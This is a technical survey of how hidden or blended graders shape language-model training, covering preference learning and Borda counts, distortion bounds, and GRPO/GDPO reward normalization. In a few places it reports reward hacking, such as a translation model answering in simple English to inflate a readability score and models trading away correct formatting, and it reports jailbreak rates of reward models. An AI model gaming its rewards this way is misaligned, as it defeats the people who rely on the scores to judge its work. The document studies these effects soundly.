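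A stronger penalty doesn't solve this. A reward function can meet the condition only if the reference policy earns at least as much under it as under the original reward. The even reference policy earns 0.45 under the blended reward but only 0.25 from the reader, so the guarantee never covers her. In general, it can't cover every hidden grader unless they all agree on the answers the reference policy might give. The blended reward is the graders' average, so the reference policy can't earn more under every grader than it does under the blend. Increasing the penalty also moves the policy toward the reference rather than toward the worst-case policy, so here the share of A falls toward one-half and never reaches one-third.

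The guarantee has other limits. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) point out that the set of protected rewards depends on the policy, and that the entropy term has to be fairly large to provide much robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues add that a larger penalty protects against bigger changes but guarantees a lower return.

Penalties in language-model training can be tiny. One experiment described below used a coefficient of 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If training made a response a million times more likely than it was under the reference policy, the adversary would change that response's reward by only about 0.014. A penalty that small may still help stabilize training, but it provides almost no protection against a grader with different preferences.

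### When the agent gets several tries

Randomizing makes more sense if the agent can try more than once. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) consider an agent that keeps trying until it finds one hidden target, without remembering earlier attempts. If target i has probability wᵢ and the policy chooses it with probability pᵢ, the expected number of tries is Σ wᵢ/pᵢ. This is smallest when pᵢ is proportional to the square root of wᵢ.

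If the two targets have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, an agent without memory should try the likelier one two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 tries on average. If it always tried the likelier target, it would have a one in five chance of never succeeding. An agent with memory could try the likelier target first and then the other, which takes 1.2 tries on average, so randomizing is useful here mostly because the agent can't remember what it has tried.

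GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method around several tries. They call it ROSA, for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions". The policy produces n independent answers, one reward function drawn at random scores all of them, and only the best score counts:

average of max[ r(y₁), …, r(yₙ) ]

The average is over both the answers and the choice of reward function. With n = 1, this is the ordinary blended objective.

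Suppose there are m equally likely reward functions, and each gives 1 to its own favorite answer and 0 to everything else. If the policy gives favorite i with probability pᵢ, at least one of n answers matches it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The objective is therefore

(1/m) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

For n of at least 2, each further increase in a favorite's probability adds less than the one before. The best policy therefore gives each of the m favorites with probability 1/m. The ordinary average is the same however the probability is divided among the favorites, so ROSA selects one of many tied policies without lowering average reward.

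When some reward functions are likelier than others, the best policy still favors the likelier ones, but less strongly as n increases. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives the favorite of the likelier function 80% of the time for n = 2, 67% for n = 3 and 59% for n = 5. It may also never give an unlikely function's favorite. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and n = 2, it gives the first function's favorite 2/3 of the time, the second's 1/3 of the time, and never the third's.

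GX-Chen and colleagues present ROSA as a way to get diversity without sacrificing expected reward, but this only works when the favorites are tied. At odds of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy for n = 2 gets an average reward of 0.68 per answer, while always giving the likelier favorite gets 0.8. ROSA can also move a policy away from a good compromise. In the three-answer example at even odds with n = 2, the best ROSA policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The better of its two answers scores 0.79 on average, compared with 0.7 for always giving C, but a user who sees only one answer gets 0.58 on average and would be better off with C.

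### Testing ROSA with noisy judges

During training, ROSA gives an answer credit only for what it adds to the best score in its group. If two answers both earn 1 from a grader, neither gets credit for that grader, and the update favors answers that satisfy other graders. Larger groups aren't always better, because once most groups satisfy every grader, there is little left to learn from. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using between 2 and 2m answers per group.

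The first experiment with ROSA used two reward functions that were exact opposites. Their average was always zero, so ordinary policy-gradient training learned nothing. ROSA learned to produce both kinds of answer, each about half the time.

They then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on competition math problems with four reward functions. Each gave a reward of 1 to correct answers in a different length range, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved just as many problems for a given number of attempts. This experiment used the KL coefficient of 0.001.

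The experiment closest to the hidden-grader problem used eight judges for each math problem. Each judge accepted a single final answer, and the model wasn't told which judges had the right one. In separate runs, six, three or one of the eight judges were correct. ROSA was more robust to the incorrect judges than ordinary policy-gradient training. It also did better than two cautious methods, one that used the lowest of the eight scores and one that used the average minus the standard deviation. On AIME 2025, a set of harder problems absent from training, a ROSA-trained model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts.

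The cautious methods were unlikely to do well in this experiment. When the judges accept different answers, every answer's lowest score is 0, so a method that maximizes the lowest score has nothing to learn from. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average works if six of the eight judges are correct, since the right answer then scores 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. If only three are correct, it scores 0.38 − 0.48 = −0.11, which is worse than the 0 for an answer that no judge accepts, so training would push the model away from correct answers. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative, although it counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which favors a method that spreads its answers.

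### People who do not know which measure will count

Economists have studied hidden reward functions as a way to stop workers from gaming their incentives. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer analyze a worker who divides effort between two tasks, both of which the manager wants done. The worker finds one task easier, but the manager doesn't know which. If both tasks pay the same, the worker does only the easier one.

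The manager can instead keep the worker uncertain about which task will pay more. In the simplest case, a coin flip decides which task counts, and the worker chooses efforts e₁ and e₂ before learning the result. The worker earns b per unit of measured performance on the task that counts. The worker's cost of effort depends on e₁ + c·e₂, where c is greater than 1 because the second task is harder.

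A worker who cares only about average pay still does just the easier task, since a unit of effort on either task earns b/2 on average. A risk-averse worker worries about the coin landing on the neglected task. Suppose the worker's dissatisfaction with low pay follows the same exponential formula as Bäuerle and Rieder's criterion. An extra unit of effort on task i is then worth an amount proportional to exp(−ηb·eᵢ), so it is worth more on the task with less effort. When the worker does both tasks, these values must be in the same ratio as the costs, 1 to c, which gives

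e₁ − e₂ = ln(c) / (ηb)

Doubling the worker's risk aversion halves the gap between the two efforts. The gap is also smaller when the stakes are higher or the tasks are closer in difficulty.

An opaque scheme exposes the worker to more risk for each unit of effort, and the manager has to pay the worker for bearing it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer compare opaque schemes with the best transparent alternative, in which the worker chooses from a menu of contracts. Opacity is more likely to be worthwhile when the manager strongly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one and is quite risk-averse. It is also more likely to be worthwhile when the errors in measuring performance are small or strongly correlated between the tasks.

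Edward Lazear's 2006 paper *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* shows that hiding what will be measured can increase effort even without risk aversion, but can also reduce it. Suppose a course has ten topics, an exam covers two of them, and a student earns 1 point for each tested topic learned. If the teacher announces the two topics, the student learns them as long as each takes effort worth less than 1 point. If the teacher keeps them secret, every topic is worth 0.2 points on average. A student who needs effort worth 0.1 points per topic then learns all ten instead of two, while one who needs effort worth 0.5 points learns none. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce the tested topics when learning is hard and keep them secret when it is easy. By the same logic, police should reveal where they are if there are too few of them to deter speeding everywhere.

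The two models differ because in Lazear's, studying one topic doesn't make another harder. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer's, the worker can move effort freely between tasks, and only risk aversion keeps the worker from putting it all into the easier one.

In laboratory experiments, people also seem to spread their choices when risk aversion gives them no reason to. When guessing which option will pay off, people in many experiments choose each option about as often as it wins. This is called probability matching, and it gets fewer guesses right than always choosing the likelier option. Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper cites a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the likelier option. These experiments concern repeated guesses rather than effort at work, so they don't directly test either economic model.

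Like a worker who cares only about average pay, a language model trained to maximize its average score gains nothing by giving up some of that average to improve its worst case. Hiding the grader therefore makes a compromise answer the best policy only if that answer already has the highest average score. For example, if the score is a plain weighted sum and every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, the rubric dropout that Yang and colleagues used reduces each criterion's average contribution by the same factor. The best policy stays the same, so any benefit must come from how dropout changes the course of training.

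## Preference comparisons blend hidden judges by votes, not by average utility

The results so far assume numerical scores, but human judges usually just pick the better of two answers. If nobody records which judge made each choice, a reward model fitted to the choices has to blend the judges' preferences, and it ranks answers by how often they win rather than by their average score.

### Fitting scores to choices

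The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a judge picks a is

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons, which maximizes the probability of the recorded choices. If a single judge's choices follow the formula, training on enough comparisons recovers that judge's scores, up to an added constant.

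*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the reward model fitted to preference comparisons when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the model. Hidden context could be the judge's identity, the criterion in the judge's instructions, or the day of the week.

The paper's main example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers say whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users gain 10 from the information and the other 80% lose 1 because they have to read past it. The mean utility of including it is 0.2·10 − 0.8·1 = +1.2. But if each user picks the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons go against including it. The fitted difference in scores is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, so the chatbot learns to leave the information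 out. The comparisons would be the same even if the gain were 10,000 instead of 10.

### Why the fitted score follows the Borda count

An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating another option, taken over all judges and all other options. It is equivalent to the voting rule of the same name. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score ranks options exactly by Borda count, given unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

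The reason is short. At the best fit, a small change in r(a) no longer reduces the loss, so the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. This gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over all options c

where p(a, c) is the share of comparisons that a wins against c, and a comparison of a with itself counts as 1/2 on both sides. The right side adds up a's actual win rates, and the left side adds up the predicted ones. The fit therefore gets every option's total right, even when no set of scores could reproduce each pair's result. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every option, so a higher total means a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

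In the coding example, grader T prefers A to C and C to B, while grader R has the opposite order. If each makes half the comparisons and neither makes mistakes, every pair splits evenly and all three answers get the same score. If T makes 55% of the comparisons, A gets the highest score. In both cases, C had the highest average when the graders gave numerical scores, but the comparisons don't show this.

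In other cases the Borda count ranks a compromise above the option with the highest mean utility. Suppose 60% of users value options X, Y and Z at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1.

| Option | Mean utility | Win rates | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.0 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 1.4 | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 0.4 | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

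Y gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last, but X has much higher mean utility and a majority prefers it to each rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can differ from the mean-utility ranking even when the majority agrees with mean utility on every pair. Some trainers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to one that counts how many rivals an option defeats. X would win under that rule.

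The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If the 60% claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would drop to 40% and their favorite, X, would win.

The result also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose the reader makes 55% of the comparisons in the coding example, so B leads A by 55% to 45%. If we add a second version of A that both graders find slightly worse, A always beats its copy, which raises A's count to 63%, while B stays at 55%. A becomes the top answer although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. This problem is realistic because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that makes near-copies share one answer's weight, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

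Real reward models can't score every answer independently. If the score has to be a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer below another even though every judge prefers the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same few parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong.

### When votes and average utility agree

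Each user's utility for an option is the mean across users plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and mean utility give the same ranking if the deviations are independent across options, have the same distribution for each option, and meet a mild technical requirement that normal and uniform distributions satisfy.

That describes random mistakes better than lasting differences in taste. A reader who likes brevity will favor all the short answers, so the deviations aren't independent. In the college example, users disagree a lot about the answer that includes the information but not at all about the one that omits it, so the deviations don't have the same distribution for both answers.

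Improving the fitting method can't solve the problem in general. If the low-income users' gain were 3 instead of 10, the mean utility of including the information would be 0.2·3 − 0.8·1 = −0.2. Leaving it out would then be better, but the comparisons would be the same. Any algorithm that uses only comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result.

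Inconsistent choices carry some information about how much people care, because someone who is nearly indifferent will sometimes pick one answer and sometimes the other. If each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, the high-income users pick the answer with the information 27% of the time and the low-income users almost always do. That answer then wins 42% of comparisons instead of 20%, which is still less than half. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility result to choices of this kind, as long as the comparisons are anonymous.

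Mean utility isn't necessarily the better target. The Borda count can also be written as an average over judges, with each judge's utility for an option replaced by the option's percentile in that judge's ranking. Tripling one judge's utilities therefore changes nothing when choices are consistent. This removes the need for common units and keeps a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result, a possibility that Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous. But it also ignores real differences in how much people have at stake.

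### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the network learns a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a) for each answer, and the predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The other version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it doesn't shrink to zero as comparisons accumulate. If an answer beats strong and weak rivals about equally often, a wide distribution fits its record better than any single score.

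The method also gives an overall measure of hidden context, r². This is the variance of the answers' mean scores, divided by that variance plus the average variance of the answers' score distributions. A low r² means much of the variation in scores comes from something missing from the reward model's input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main experiment used a public Anthropic dataset in which judges compared half the pairs of responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward models couldn't see which criterion applied to each pair. They were then tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot produce something harmful. Each jailbreak prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it agreed with human judges on ordinary prompts.

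| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

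The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, and the standard model trained on both kinds of data fell between the two specialized models. The improvement came from scoring each answer by its 0.01 quantile, the value that its distribution falls below only 1% of the time. Learning distributions without this scoring didn't help. Harmful but helpful responses tended to have wide distributions, so the pessimistic score penalized them.

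The mean-and-deviation version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The other version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, but 0.53 was the mixed-data result in the first and the harmlessness result in the second, so no fixed value of r² reveals a hidden criterion. The experiment dates from 2023 and tested reward models on fixed pairs of responses rather than chatbots trained with those models, so its jailbreak rates are weak evidence about current systems.

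The impossibility result also applies to distributional preference learning. In the coding example at even odds, every pair splits evenly, and equal means fit those splits perfectly whatever the standard deviations are. The method therefore can't detect that the graders agree about C and disagree about A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone never determine the means and standard deviations uniquely. It solves this by adding two absolute labels for each response, which record whether the response's quality exceeds each of two thresholds.

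The method also treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, even though the same judge compares both. Allowing for correlation makes the ambiguity worse, because *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that infinitely many models with correlated utilities predict the same pairwise choices. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking judges to pick the best of three answers removes nearly all of this ambiguity under suitable assumptions.

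### How much average utility the votes can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks answer a over answer b with probability σ(β·(u(a) − u(b))), so when β is large, users nearly always pick the answer they prefer. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1. They calculate this ratio for the population that makes it largest, assuming unlimited data.

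If each user contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. The proof uses a population in which one special answer is better than the rest but the data don't reveal which one it is. For β = 5, suppose about 20% of users value the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks the special answer over any other 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, which averages to 50% across the population. All the other pairs split evenly too. The special answer has a mean utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but a method could find it among many answers only by luck.

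Without a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, ordinary reward learning selects the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most D(β)². For large β, the distortion is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable amount.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves D(β) exactly. It doesn't fit scores. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. Such a policy always exists, though it may have to randomize, for example when majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The proof bounds the curve σ by a straight line. If U is mean utility, then for any two answers

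P(a beats b) − 1/2 ≤ β · [ U(a)/4 − ℓ·U(b) ], with ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

The bound is linear, so it still holds after averaging over the answers that two policies give. If a comes from the Nash policy and b from the policy with the highest mean utility, the left side is at least 0, so the highest mean utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(β) times that of the Nash policy. Nash learning still relies on votes. In the coding example, if T makes 55% of the comparisons without mistakes, Nash learning picks A, as the Borda count does.

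The difference between the methods grows when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. In a numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' construction, with β = 5, the population has a 97% majority and a 3% minority.

| Answer | Utility for the 97% | Utility for the 3% | Mean utility | Win rate against the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | n/a |
| Decent | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
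| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

If the popular answer appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as either of the others, the win rates against it determine the scores, and the niche answer scores higher than the decent one. This is harmless if the policy can give the popular answer. But if the reference policy almost never gives that answer, the penalty rules it out, and training shifts the policy toward the niche answer, which has less than a sixth of the decent one's mean utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with β in such cases, and that it has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. Nash learning still achieves D(β). Their exponential example requires comparisons that look very different from the reference policy's own answers, and they leave open how large the distortion can be when the two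 match.

Shirali and colleagues tested how easily the choice of comparisons can change a ranking, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136. They also showed that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, follows the Borda count.

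### Measuring how much each judge cares

Some remedies need no new data but assume more about the population. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that when the differences between answers are normally distributed, the usual fit gives more weight to users whose choices vary more, so people who are sure of what they want count least. Their method replaces the usual loss with the number of choices the scores get wrong. If users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the mean, the majority in each pair prefers the answer with the higher mean utility, and the method recovers the mean-utility ranking. In simulations with artificial personas, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. In the college example, utilities aren't symmetric, so this method would also leave the information out.

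Other methods collect several choices about the same pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that mean utility can be recovered from unanimous votes when one user of each type votes and all follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Each user's odds of picking a over b are e raised to the user's utility for a minus their utility for b. The odds of a unanimous vote for a, rather than for b, are the product of these odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the utility differences. In the college example, with one low-income user and four high-income users, the sum is 10 − 4 = 6, and dividing by 5 gives the correct mean, 1.2.

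In this group, though, only about one vote in 190 would be unanimous, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, a loss that trains a policy directly can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores every vote with disagreement. They tested the idea on the language model Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of user who preferred responses of different lengths. Using unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get a label for every pair, they repeated each vote until it was unanimous, which would be expensive with real people.

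Repeating a comparison with the same user can also show how much that user cares. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask each user about the same pair d times. If a wins W times, one of their methods estimates the user's difference in utility as

(1/β) · (H(W) − H(d − W)), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

With d = 1, this only counts votes. With d = 5 and β = 1, a 5–0 result counts as 2.28 and a 3–2 result as 0.33, so users who choose consistently have more influence. The bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the smallest gap in mean utility between two options is Δ, the number of repeats needed grows as log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better, though a method that randomizes the number of repeats needs only a constant number on average.

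Strong preferences remain hard to measure because their only sign is that a user almost never chooses inconsistently. In the college example, this estimate would favor including the information only after 31 repeats per user, even with unlimited users. The theory also assumes that each repeat is an independent choice, but a person may remember their last answer. Current data are also sparse. Aiyer and Shao point out that the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user. Response times might reveal the strength of a preference more easily. *ResponseRank* (2025) used them to recover differences in utility better than the standard fit did.

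Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by making part of the hidden context visible. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume that a chatbot knows which groups a user belongs to, perhaps from account settings, and can answer different users differently. Their method extends Nash learning so that D(β) holds for every group, even when groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per user. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. When group membership doesn't help predict what people want, the worst-case limit is the same as before.

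## How training sets the weights in the blend

Suppose a designer sends half of the coding assistant's answers to the tests and half to the reader. By the averaging theorem, the best policy maximizes an even blend of the two graders' scores. Training moves the assistant toward that policy only if the updates also weight the graders equally. Many training methods rescale the scores before each update, which can unintentionally change the weights.

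### The policy gradient and the geometric mixture

The basic policy-gradient update follows the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), in which only the reward depends on who scores the response. If grader i scores it with probability wᵢ, averaging over the choice of grader gives r̄(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), the update for the blended reward with the designer's own weights. A single update may follow only the tests or only the reader, but the differences average out over many small updates.

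With a KL penalty of strength κ, the best policy has a simple formula. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r̄(y)/κ) / Z

where π₀ is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same exponential form for a single penalized update. Now let πᵢ be the policy that training on grader i alone would produce, with the same penalty. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula splits into a product:

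π(y) is proportional to π₁(y)^w1 · π₂(y)^w2 · … · π_N(y)^wN

This is a normalized geometric mixture of the single-grader policies. The table shows it for the coding example at even odds, with κ = 0.2 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often. The last column is the ordinary average of the two single-grader policies.

| Answer | Trained on tests alone | Trained on reader alone | Trained on the blend | Ordinary average |
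|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 1% | 21% | 41% |
| B | 1% | 81% | 21% | 41% |
| C | 18% | 18% | 58% | 18% |

Training on either grader alone makes C a minor answer, but training on the blend makes it the most common. Multiplying probabilities favors answers that both policies give fairly often and nearly rules out any answer that either policy almost never gives. If an assistant could tell which grader was active, its average behavior would match the last column.

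### One grader per answer or one per group

GRPO, the method whose rescaling interfered with stated penalties for wrong answers, turns each reward in a group into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Its effect on hidden graders depends on whether each answer in the group gets its own grader or one grader scores them all.

Suppose each answer gets its own. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation settle near fixed values m and σ, whichever graders happened to score which answers. The average advantage of answer y is then

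(r̄(y) − m) / σ

Since m and σ are the same for every answer to the prompt, the update still follows the blended reward. Dividing by σ only makes some prompts count more than others. This is approximate in a small group, because σ varies with which graders are drawn.

If grader i scores the whole group instead, the mean and standard deviation are that grader's own, mᵢ and σᵢ. Averaging over the choice of grader gives

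Σᵢ wᵢ · (rᵢ(y) − mᵢ) / σᵢ

The weight of grader i is now wᵢ/σᵢ instead of wᵢ. If the two graders are equally likely and their scores have spreads of 0.5 and 0.05, the second grader gets ten times the weight of the first in raw units, so a gap of 0.1 in its scores counts as much as a gap of 1 in the first grader's.

The reader who scores A, C and B at 0.6, 0.67 and 0.7 has almost no influence when her raw scores are blended with the tests at even odds, because her spread is a tenth of theirs. Suppose the assistant currently gives the three answers equally often. If each answer gets its own grader, training favors A most, because A's average score of 0.8 is the highest. With the same graders, scores and odds, if one grader scores the whole group, dividing by the reader's spread restores her influence. Training then raises the probability of C and lowers that of both A and B.

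When a group contains only two kinds of answer, the division removes all information about how far apart a grader scores them. In the two-answer example, the tests score A 1 point higher than B, and the reader scores B half a point higher than A. If the tests are active 40% of the time, A has the higher blended reward, 0.4 against 0.3. But whole-group normalization makes the two gaps the same size, so training moves toward B because the reader is active 60% of the time.

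The weights also change during training, because σᵢ is the spread of scores among the answers the policy currently gives. As a grader's scores converge, its weight per point rises, but once the scores are identical, the grader contributes nothing. Dividing by the spread also complicates the earlier conclusion about rubric dropout, which scores each group on one subset of the criteria. If the trainer divides by the group's spread, each subset has its own divisor, so dropout can shift the relative weights of the criteria even when each is equally likely to be dropped. Leaving out the division would restore the designer's weights but can cause other problems.

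### Normalizing each reward separately

When every grader scores every answer, ordinary GRPO adds the scores and then normalizes the total. This keeps the relative weights as written but lets the reward that varies most dominate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, in a large group with uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their method normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

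One test of MO-GRPO used translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In an extreme case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in simple English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the translations but played no part in training, rated the MO-GRPO model's output above the original model's in 69% of cases, compared with 36% for the GRPO model. MO-GRPO also had the higher win rate on the two other models tested.

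GRPO raised the sum it was maximizing, although Ichihara and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking. The two scores added up to 1.32 before training, 1.50 after GRPO and 1.35 after MO-GRPO. The plain sum was a poor measure of translation quality, and normalization helped by replacing it with a different blend.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the same method while addressing a different problem. For a group of two answers scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1, GRPO assigns advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71 whether the answers' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so an answer that satisfies both rewards gets no more credit than one that satisfies a single reward. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results using the designer's weights, and normalizes again across the whole batch. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41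 and +1.41.

Averaged over five runs on a tool-calling task, GDPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Part of the gain may come from a change in weights, because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model learned to call tools, but 0% of its answers were correctly formatted.

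Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out what GDPO maximizes if its normalizing constants are held fixed. On each prompt, reward k has weight wₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is the reward's spread within the group. These are the same weights that a hidden grader gets, on average, when one grader scores each group. They also point out that if all the answers in a group are correct and differ only slightly in length, GDPO scales those differences up to full size, so the length reward gets a large weight on the prompts where it matters least.

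### When changing the written weights does little

Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition math with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, expecting the model to put correctness first. On AIME, the hardest of the math benchmarks, the share of overlong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under both GRPO and GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

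They attribute this to the length reward being so much easier to earn that the model pursues it at almost any weight. GDPO's division by the standard deviation may add to the effect. If half of a group of 16 answers are too long, the standard deviation of the length reward is 0.5, but if only one is too long, the standard deviation is 0.24. The weight per point therefore doubles as overlong answers become rare, which is enough to cancel a halving of the written weight. This can't be the main reason, because GRPO keeps the relative weights as written, and changing them had just as little effect there. A simpler possibility is that the same policy is best over a wide range of weights, as C is in the coding example.

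Changing the length reward function worked better than changing its weight. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this conditional reward, lowering the length weight also had a steadier effect.

### Correcting for correlated rewards

Separate normalization leaves another way for weights to change. If two rewards rise and fall together, the variation they share enters the sum twice. Olaleye and colleagues remove the overlap by whitening, which transforms the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the written weights w1 and w2 become

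v1 = a·w1 − b·w2 and v2 = a·w2 − b·w1

where a = ½[1/√(1−ρ) + 1/√(1+ρ)] and b = ½[1/√(1−ρ) − 1/√(1+ρ)].

The subtraction makes the smaller weight negative when the correlation ρ exceeds 2·w1·w2/(w1² + w2²). With weights of 1 and 0.3, this limit is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so training pushes the second reward down.

In an experiment on grade-school math, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for a correct answer in the requested format, so the two were almost identical. Accuracy kept rising during training, but the average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500 because the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

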